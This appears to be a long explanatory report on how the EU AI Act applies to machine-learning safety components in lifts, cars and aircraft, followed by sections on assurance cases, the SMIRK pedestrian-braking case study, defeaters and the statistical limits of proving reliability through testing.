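| Aircraft: a network reads signs and warns of a holding position | Section B, with a limit explained below | The Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 into account in certain aviation rules | None |

Machinery and cars are both in Section B, but the Commission's duties for them differ considerably. For machinery, it must adopt new health and safety requirements that ensure the Act's requirements "are reflected" and that apply by a fixed date. The new requirements must also cover quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports. For cars and aircraft, the Commission need only take the Act's technical requirements into account, and only when it makes rules under the provisions concerned. It could consider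 a requirement and conclude that existing vehicle rules already cover it.

Article 107 covers updates to the list of technical acts that a vehicle must satisfy for type approval. Article 109 covers the Commission's rules on automated vehicles. Emergency braking in a car with a human driver falls under other parts of the regulation that Article 109 amends, and those parts don't contain the instruction. The instruction therefore applies to an ordinary pedestrian detector only through the type-approval list.

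The original Act amended six articles of the EU's basic aviation regulation, on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The 2026 regulation amends seven more, on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The European Parliament and Council call this a technical correction. It changes little for an aircraft manufacturer, because the original Act had already amended the airworthiness articles.

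The limit mentioned in the table comes from Annex I, whose aviation entry covers the design and production of aircraft "where it concerns unmanned aircraft". Read literally, this means that an ML component in a crewed airliner is not high-risk under Article 6(1). This makes little practical difference, because the sentences inserted into aviation law refer to "safety components" and not to high-risk systems, so the Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 into account for crewed aircraft too.

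Article 60a is the only new provision that could directly affect a carmaker's testing. Member states may let manufacturers of Section B products test high-risk systems in real conditions, under a plan agreed with the national authority, to see whether the systems meet Articles 8 to 15. A carmaker could use such a trial to prepare for requirements that don't yet bind it.

### What happens on 2 August 2028

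The high-risk rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

Some summaries suggest that the 2028 date applies directly to vehicle components. ERTICO writes that high-risk obligations for product safety AI will take effect then, and gives vehicle safety components as its example. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the date to systems "embedded as safety components" and covered by sectoral safety legislation, without distinguishing Section A from Section B.

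The dates in Article 113 don't widen the scope of the provisions they apply to, though the confusion is understandable because that article also refers to systems that are high-risk under "Article 6(1) and Annex I" without separating the annex's sections. Article 2(2) excludes Section B products from the high-risk requirements, so the only one of these rules that starts to apply to a car's pedestrian detector on 2 August 2028 is Article 6(1), which classifies the detector as high-risk but imposes no duties. Recital 27 confirms this reading. It describes systems in Section B products as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act and states that the sector laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

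The instruction to the Commission has applied since 27 July 2026. Carmakers and aircraft makers should therefore watch for new sector rules, which could come before August 2028 or well after.

Article 2(2) covers only systems that are high-risk because of the product they are in. Annex III lists emotion recognition, so from December 2027 the Act may apply directly to a cabin camera that infers whether the driver is angry. The same date applies to AI safety components used to manage road traffic, such as a network that controls traffic lights.

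### The evidence that Articles 9 to 15 call for

The requirements apply in full to the lift-door detector. Under Article 9, its manufacturer must run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The manufacturer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as children playing with the doors. It must reduce these risks through design where technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and overall.

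Article 9 also requires tests before sale "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, the manufacturer might require the detector to miss no more than 1 in 10,000 people standing in the doorway. Setting the number in advance stops the manufacturer from choosing a threshold to fit the result. But the Act contains no such numbers, so a manufacturer that chose 1 in 100 would have to defend that figure to the notified body without a legal limit to compare it with.

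Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Manufacturers must document where the data came from and how they labelled them, look for gaps, and examine them for biases that could affect safety or lead to discrimination. The data must also suit the place of use. A team that recorded every image in bright office lobbies would have to consider whether the images represent a dim car park. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its intended setting is presumed to meet the place-of-use requirement.

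Article 11 requires technical documentation before sale, and Annex IV lists its contents. They include:

- the system's purpose, versions, hardware and architecture;
- the main design choices and assumptions, and what the system is designed to optimise;
- the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data;
- the test procedures, the metrics and the reasons they are appropriate, with dated and signed reports;
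- the risk management system, later changes and the plan for monitoring after sale.

The manufacturer keeps this file for ten years. It overlaps with the training records that Durand and colleagues recommend, but Annex IV doesn't mention initial weights or random seeds, which are needed to repeat a training run exactly. Annex IV also doesn't require an assurance case, so a file could contain every item on the list but no explanation of why the test results support the claim that the lift is safe.

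Articles 12 and 13 mainly concern the system in use. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how it works. The Act specifies what the log must contain for biometric identification, but for products it leaves the choice to the manufacturer. A log that records only detections would contain nothing about a person the detector missed. Article 13 requires instructions that state the expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it.

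Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They should be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. But an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a driver has no time to review a braking decision made half a second before a collision. The Act qualifies these duties with "as appropriate and proportionate", so a sector regulator would have to work out what oversight means in such cases.

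Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Manufacturers must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve redundancy or fail-safe plans, and protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that many systems still have no agreed way to measure the appropriate level.

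Unlike the aviation documents, the Act permits systems that keep learning after sale. Their manufacturers must control feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new inputs. Changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new assessment.

### Quality management, assessment and monitoring

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, changes and incident reports, and a statement of who is responsible for what. These documents are process evidence, so a notified body would still need the test results to know how often the lift's detector misses people.

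Under Article 43, a Section A product goes through its usual conformity assessment, which also covers the Act's requirements. If product law lets a manufacturer skip third-party assessment because it has followed harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or substitutes adopted by the Commission, for all of the Act's technical requirements. A substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose, requires a new assessment. Retraining the door detector on new images could count as one.

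Article 72 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime and to check whether it still meets the requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission should have adopted a binding template for the plan by February 2026, but lawmakers dropped it. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template that the European Parliament and Council describe as voluntary. Under Article 19, manufacturers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died.

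The Act makes an exception for older designs. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a lift system before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to launch early and leave the design unchanged, even if retraining would improve the detector.

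### Counterparts in the road and aviation standards

The next table compares the Act with the documents that car and aircraft developers already use. The matches are approximate and have no official status.

| AI Act | Nearest road counterpart | Nearest aviation counterpart | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 9, risk management | Hazard analysis and ASIL in ISO 26262; triggering conditions in ISO 21448 | System safety assessment and DAL | The Act adds fundamental rights but has no severity scale and no numerical targets |
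| Art. 10, data | Data lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA objectives DM-01 to DM-07 | Safety standards deal with bias mainly where it causes a hazard, and the Act also covers discrimination |
| Art. 11 and Annex IV, documentation | ISO 26262 safety case; ISO/PAS 8800 assurance argument | DO-178C life-cycle records; EASA LM-05 and LM-15 | The Act requires no structured safety argument |
| Art. 12, logging | Field data in ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA DA-02 requirement to record data in service | ISO 26262 and DO-178C don't require the software to keep such logs |
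| Art. 13, information for users | Owner's manual | Flight manual | The Act requires a declared level of accuracy |
| Art. 14, human oversight | Controllability ratings; foreseeable misuse in ISO 21448 | EASA's AI levels and human-factors objectives | The Act doesn't specify how much time or information a person needs |
| Art. 15, accuracy and robustness | Safety-related properties and tests in ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA LM-04 and LM-09 to LM-14 | "Appropriate" has no number; the two industries treat cybersecurity in separate standards |
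| Art. 17, quality management | Safety management in ISO 26262 | DO-178C planning, configuration management and quality assurance | Not among the requirements the Commission must take into account for cars and aircraft |
| Art. 43, conformity assessment | Type approval | Type certification | The Act's rights to see data and model don't carry over automatically |
| Art. 72, monitoring after sale | Reports required of automated vehicles; field data in ISO/PAS 8800 | Occurrence reporting and continued airworthiness | Not among the requirements the Commission must take into account for cars and aircraft |

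The Act's clearest addition is its concern with fundamental rights. In an invented example, a pedestrian detector misses 1 in 1,000 people on foot and 1 in 50 people in wheelchairs, and wheelchair users make up 1 per cent of its encounters. The overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.12 per cent. An engineer who looked only at this figure would hardly notice that the detector is 20 times as likely to miss wheelchair users. A careful analysis under ISO 21448 might treat a wheelchair as a triggering condition. The Act approaches the same weakness through the groups of people affected. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the groups on whom the system is intended to be used, and Article 9 requires attention to children and other vulnerable groups.

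To check whether a pedestrian detector misses people of one ethnic origin more often, a team has to record the ethnic origin of the people in its test images, which data protection law restricts. The 2026 regulation created a legal basis for this kind of bias check in Article 4a, and ERTICO tells mobility companies that they can now use it. But Article 2(2) does not list Article 4a among the provisions that apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. On that wording, the detector's maker would need a different legal basis.

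The Act sets no numerical targets, but DO-178C and ISO/PAS 8800 don't set a maximum failure rate either. The larger difference is that the Act has no scale like the ASILs or DALs. It applies the same articles to every high-risk system and relies on words such as "appropriate" to separate demanding cases from easy ones. If the Commission copied Articles 9 to 15 into vehicle law unchanged, an assessor would still need ASILs to decide how much evidence is enough.

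### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

EU product laws usually state broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. When the Commission cites a European standard in the Official Journal, the standard becomes a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption can be rebutted. Using the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses another method has to show for itself that its product meets the law.

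ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 and DO-178C don't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. An international standard can serve as the basis for a harmonised one, but the Commission still has to cite the European version. Even then, the presumption would cover only the requirements that the standard addresses, so a standard that deals only with safety would not cover fundamental rights.

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the Act. The work is late, and the first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, got there in October 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, lists the absence of harmonised standards among the problems that made compliance harder than expected. The European Parliament and Council also gave the delay in the standards as a reason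 for postponing the high-risk rules in July 2026.

The Commission had proposed that the rules for products apply 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Manufacturers therefore know when their duties begin, but those duties will begin even if the standards are late again. In that case the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity. If it adopts none, manufacturers that normally assess their own products against standards will need a third-party assessment.

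Until there are standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation, machinery makers can follow those written for the AI Act and benefit from the presumption of conformity under machinery law. Lawmakers provided nothing similar for cars or aircraft. The new regulation does tell the Commission to request joint standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and the Annex I product laws together. Such standards could still influence car and aircraft developers, since a regulator that needs an accepted way to check training data may well use one.

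### One law for AI, or one for each sector

The treatment of cars and aircraft became a model in the negotiations over the 2026 regulation. In March, several business organisations warned Parliament and the Council about overlapping and possibly conflicting duties. Niestadt reports that they wanted lawmakers to put AI requirements for already regulated products into the sector laws. The Commission's original proposal did not amend the Machinery Regulation. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over Annex I delayed it. Machinery eventually moved to Section B, while the other Section A products stayed in Section A. For these remaining products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit because product law already gives equal or better protection.

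The need for testable requirements is a stronger argument for sector rules than overlap with the Act. Broad requirements become testable only once someone applies them to a product. What counts as halting in a safe state, for example, differs between a lift and an aircraft on final approach, and EASA knows more about the aircraft than a general AI authority would. Overlap is a weaker argument because the Act already lets manufacturers keep a single technical file and build the risk and quality management it requires into their existing systems.

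Supporters of a horizontal law (one set of rules for all sectors) reply that AI has much the same weaknesses everywhere. The European Parliament and Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, and say that the Act adds to product law without duplicating it. The Standing Committee of European Doctors has warned that changes to sector laws, such as the medical devices law, could make the Act's safeguards inapplicable. A horizontal law also places duties on manufacturers from a known date, while an instruction to the Commission provides no protection until the Commission acts on it.

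Section B hasn't applied for long enough to settle the matter. In aviation, EASA published its proposal for AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, before the instruction applied. The Commission also adopted its valet-parking rules before then, so they aren't evidence of how it will use the Act in vehicle law. Much depends on how willing each sector's regulator is to act. The arrangement for machinery reduces that dependence because it lists what the sector rules must reflect and sets a date by which they must apply. Lawmakers could have given the Commission the same terms for cars and aircraft, which would have answered the strongest objection to leaving AI to the sectors.

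## How an assurance case turns evidence into a safety claim

ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN rules on automated driving, unlike the AI Act, call for an assurance case, which explains why the evidence shows that a product is safe. Assessors can then dispute the reasoning as well as the results, which matters because a sound test may not support the claim based on it.

### The parts of an argument

Many industries draw their safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim, which GSN calls a goal, is at the top of the diagram, and arrows lead down from it through smaller claims to the evidence. The table shows the notation's parts in a fragment of an invented argument about a pedestrian detector.

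| Part | Shape in GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (goal) | Rectangle | The detector misses few enough pedestrians within its ODD |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately for day, dusk and night |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The ODD: city streets, up to 50 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The camera lens is clean |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Light affects the miss rate more than any other condition |
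| Evidence (solution) | Circle | Test report with a miss rate for each kind of light |
| Defeater | Linked to the part it challenges | All the night images come from one well-lit district |

A defeater is a reason a step in the argument might fail. It can contradict a claim ("the detector misses people in wheelchairs") or cast doubt on the evidence ("a tenth of the labels are wrong"). It can also challenge the inference from the evidence to the claim, as in the table. The night-time miss rate may be accurate for the well-lit district but a poor guide to an unlit road.

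Gaps in an argument are often easier to see in a diagram than in prose. The strategy in the table is valid only if day, dusk and night cover all the lighting conditions the car will drive in. A reviewer who sees the three branches side by side may ask which one covers tunnels.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives developers of ML components a GSN pattern to start from for each of six stages of development. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning with models that stay fixed after training.

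| Stage | Main artefacts | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the ML component | The component meets these requirements in its stated environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | ML safety requirements; validation results | The ML requirements express what the system needs, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; data generation log; validation results | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
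| 4. Learning | The model; development log; internal test results | The team developed the model adequately |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and log | The model meets each ML safety requirement on data kept from its developers |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour | The component still meets its requirements inside the complete system |

Each stage ends with a completed argument, and these arguments together form the component's safety case. When the team finds a problem at one stage, it often has to return to an earlier one.

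In stage 2, developers turn a requirement about the world into one about the model's output. "Identify pedestrians" might become a rule that no box the model draws around a person may be more than 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Stage 3 produces separate data sets for development, internal tests and verification. The verification team hides its images from the developers and looks for realistic ways to make the model fail.

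The patterns leave some branches of the argument for others to complete. AMLAS assumes the safety requirements it receives from the system level are correct. It also requires evidence that the test platform resembles the real one, but doesn't develop that part of the argument. This omission matters a great deal for a component that has run only in a simulator.

### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can read

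Companies seldom publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that makes a car brake for pedestrians in an emergency. The whole safety case is public, along with the code, images and test records. SMIRK came out of a two-year Swedish project between companies and researchers.

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. SMIRK isn't designed to detect people sitting or lying on the road.

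The process starts when the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLO network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether the input resembles the training data. The cage's main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so SMIRK rejects the detection if the reconstruction error is large, and leaves braking to the driver. Simple rules also check that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't in mid-air.

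All the images come from one commercial simulator. Borg and colleagues scripted 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. They divided the figures between the data sets, so the businesswoman, child and construction worker in the verification data do not appear in the training data.

One requirement leads from hazard to evidence as follows:

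1. The hazard is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian and doesn't brake. The team rated its severity very high, though the driver can still brake.
2. At system level, SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. The ML component must therefore identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds.
4. In measurable terms, it may miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
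5. The matching data requirement calls for images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD.
6. In the verification data, the detector missed a pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 images within 50 metres, or 0.18 per cent. With the safety cage it was 2,927 images, or 3.2 per cent.

The 7 per cent limit is the weakest step in this argument. It corresponds to another SMIRK requirement, 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, which Borg and colleagues took from an illustrative example in AMLAS and then checked in their own tests. They didn't derive either figure from a tolerable number of accidents.

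The next table gives the verification results for the four requirements on detection.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

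SMIRK needs the cage because the detector alone produces too many false detections, but with the cage it fails the requirement on sequences. Borg and colleagues report a pass because they use a threshold of 3 per cent in their results table, while the requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences be good. The mismatch is easy to overlook because the two numbers are far apart in a long document. Software can help keep an argument consistent with its evidence. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automatically regenerate the GSN diagram when a requirement or a verification result changes.

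In the published results, the cage adds 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involve the construction worker. The three pedestrian figures went through the same scenarios, so each accounts for about a third of the images at that distance. By that estimate, the component misses the worker in more than 8 per cent of his images within 50 metres, although the average for all three figures is well under the limit. Presumably his work clothes look unlike anything in the training images. Borg and colleagues examine children separately as the most troublesome group, but not the worker. SMIRK meets the limit because the limit applies to all pedestrians together, but SMIRK is also required to identify people regardless of their appearance.

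The consequences could be worse than a missed frame, because once the cage rejects an object, the object stays rejected. In tests of the complete system, however, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of which featured the worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios that began with the person only 15 or 20 metres away. It never braked for a simple shape. The team chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of factors such as distance, speed and angle, so that every pair of values occurred at least once.

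Borg and colleagues acknowledge limits to their case. They say nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they haven't analysed how far the argument would apply to one. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, so the network was shown very few objects other than pedestrians. Every person has the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a simpler one. The case doesn't cover deliberate attacks. The partner companies were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which weakens the process evidence.

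### Objections to assurance cases

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to be approved, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

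Developers can also word a claim so that no result could contradict it. A test result could contradict SMIRK's limit of 7 per cent. But an assessor who disagrees with the claim that its data are "sufficient" can't show that the claim is false unless someone first states what would make the data insufficient.

Review may not catch these problems. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which explores language models as reviewers, describes how manual reviews become superficial. Authors often assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. The reviewers then have to extract the argument from the documents, and may mainly check its presentation.

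In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight studied three industrial safety cases and found fallacies at a frequency they called significant. One case supported a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically in European airspace. Its most common fallacies were ones of relevance, in which a premise has no real bearing on the conclusion. The study couldn't measure what share of flaws reviewers catch, because nobody knew how many flaws the cases contained. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known flaws in a case and count how many the reviewers find. Published results of that kind are hard to find.

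There is also no agreed way to combine confidence in sub-claims into confidence in the main claim. Suppose a claim rests on ten sub-claims that must all be true, and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the main claim is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the sub-claims are either all true or all false, because the ten doubts share one source, it is 95 per cent. If no two sub-claims can be false together, it is 50 per cent. A GSN diagram looks the same in all three cases, so an assessor cannot tell from it which figure applies.

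*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) surveys the methods proposed for such calculations. Some use Bayesian networks, which pass probabilities from the evidence up to the main claim. Others use Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates disbelief from uncertainty. Many of the methods require the analyst to supply extra numbers for every link in the argument. When other researchers tried to reproduce the published examples of several methods, they had little success or got implausible results.

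Diemert and colleagues also interviewed 19 practitioners from their professional networks. The interviewees' most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, defeaters and checklists, and they had doubts about numerical methods. One simple measure counts defeaters, so 9|10 means a team has resolved nine out of ten. A team could improve that score by listing trivial defeaters and resolving them.

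### Defeaters, independent assessors and other replies

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and Rushby answer much of this criticism with a stricter way of writing a case. Developers build the argument from only five kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts, and each kind has conditions. A team that splits a claim into day, dusk and night must also support a "side claim" that these cover everything, so the question about tunnels comes up even if no reviewer notices the gap. The team must also search systematically for defeaters and record its response to each.

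An assurance case can still succeed with an unresolved defeater. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers may be able to refute the defeater, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and they can't remove it, the case fails. Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set the thresholds, so two assessors can still disagree about which doubts are small enough to accept.

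For SMIRK, a useful defeater would have been "the safety cage rejects people whose clothes were not in the training images". *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording such doubts, with fields for the claim affected, the reviewers and their expertise, the circumstances in which the problem arises, the countermeasure and the remaining risk. Filling in the countermeasure field would have given the team a reason to look at the construction worker's results.

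Diemert and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether resolving a defeater strengthens an argument. One view is that it only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised the doubt. The other is that the argument deserves extra credit for having survived a challenge. That credit seems fair only if the search for defeaters could have found a real problem.

Published cases provide little evidence of how well such searches work. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) covers two decades of literature, but its literature search often turned up partial cases with no defeaters. The final collection contains six safety arguments from ten papers, including the taxonomy team's own work on small drones.

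A team may also be too lenient when it writes its own defeaters. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, therefore requires an independent assessment of the safety case. It lists topics and known pitfalls that the case has to address, and adds performance indicators for checking the case after release. It leaves the choice of tests to the developer and sets no maximum failure rate. An assessor can easily spot omissions with the list, but it doesn't make it easier to judge whether the data are "sufficient".

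Reviewers can miss problems even when they have a stake in the system. In the Aspen project, developers, operators and users used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to argue for and against the dependability of a software service throughout its life. *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders’ cross-validation* reports that the service still failed during the experiment.

In aviation, a working group of regulators, companies and researchers has proposed the Overarching Properties as an alternative to long lists of objectives like those in DO-178C. An applicant would argue that a system has three properties:

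- intent: the defined behaviour is the behaviour people actually need;
- correctness: the system does what the definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions;
- innocuity: anything in the system beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

None of these properties refers to lines of code, so they suit a neural network better than structural coverage does. Innocuity covers functions nobody asked for, so an applicant would have to consider whether a sign detector relies on mown grass, but the proposal gives no method for detecting such reliance. Intent is also no easier to show than before. Diemert and colleagues mention early use of a technique called iTest to judge whether aerospace systems have these properties. Reviewers examine each small argument separately and ask whether its wording, premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether they are justified in accepting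 its conclusion.

### When two pieces of evidence count as one

Two favourable test reports look stronger than one. How much stronger depends on whether the same mistake could have produced both.

Suppose a team tests a dangerous detector in a simulator. There is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out the conditions in which the detector fails, in which case the detector passes every test. Otherwise, the detector has a 10 per cent chance of passing each test by luck. Its overall chance of passing one test is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5 per cent. Its chance of passing two tests is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10², or about 6 per cent. An assessor who treated the tests as independent would square 14.5 per cent and get 2.1 per cent.

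| Tests in the simulator | Chance that the dangerous detector passes all, if the tests were independent | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% |

The chance never falls below 5 per cent, however many simulator tests the team adds. A test-track trial with a real camera could lower the chance, because the trial doesn't depend on the simulator.

SMIRK has favourable results from the internal tests, the verification data and the system tests. Engineers from a different company led the verification and used different human figures, which protects well against leaked test images and wishful thinking. But all three sets of results come from the same simulator. If its pedestrians are easier to recognise than real ones, all three sets overstate SMIRK's real-world performance.

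Different kinds of evidence can also share an assumption. AMLAS lets developers support a requirement with tests, formal proof or both. Both methods check the model against the same ML safety requirement. If no requirement covers people lying on the road, the detector can pass its tests and be formally proved to meet its requirements while missing every person lying there.

Developers can combine evidence more safely if they state what each piece depends on. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simplified emergency brake that estimates the distance to the car in front by taking the median of three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy for cars above a certain width, and the laser sensor's maker guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The third reading comes from a camera with a neural network and has no guarantee.

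When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within the permitted error, so the median must be too, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues prove this part and use their simulated tests for the remaining conditions. This gives a stronger probability guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. Their software also generates an assurance case that records which evidence supports which guarantee. A reviewer can see from it that the proof depends on the sensor makers' claims. The test results depend on the mix of traffic and weather in the simulation, which the reviewer has to compare with conditions on the roads where the car will drive.

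## How much testing can prove

An assurance case for an ML component usually depends on test results, and the number of independent tests limits how strong a claim those results can support. The limit is easiest to calculate when the component passes every test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

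(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If a component completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure probability p is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If a pedestrian detector finds the person in each of 300 independent images, its developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most about 1 per cent. If the true miss rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such 300-image tests would produce no misses. For 99.9 per cent confidence, the limit is about 6.9/n. A single failure among the n trials raises the 95 per cent limit to about 4.7/n.

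The same rule gives the amount of failure-free testing that a target requires.

| Target | Rate | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion hours |
| Major failure of an aircraft system | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | 300,000 hours |
| Undetected runway, in the analysis by Durand and colleagues | 10⁻⁴ per approach | 30,000 approaches |
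| Road deaths in the United States, 2013 | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Reported road injuries in the United States, 2013 | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. In Rushby's reconstruction of the 10⁻⁹ figure, the whole fleet flies about 10⁷ hours in its lifetime, so even if it never had a failure, that record could not support a claim below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

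### Why cleverer testing does not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA examined ways to avoid such long tests. They assumed a slightly different target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

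Developers normally repair a program after each failure. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the resulting improvement in six programs, using published data. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of the 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

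Testing faster than real time helps with slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing would take little more than a year. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would be no faster than real time. Somebody also has to decide whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

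Redundancy could be another way around the limits of testing, but only if the systems fail independently. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours would seldom fail together, yet Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used a Bayesian argument to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An observer who knows nothing useful about a system except that it has run for some time without failing should give it only about even odds of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify little confidence that the system will run for the next million without failing.

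### 275 million miles

The best-known version of the calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers in terms of deaths. Covering that distance would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

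This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, since the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years to record that many, and safer cars would take even longer.

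The number of miles needed also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough, but a car with exactly the same fatality rate as human drivers would pass the test half the time.

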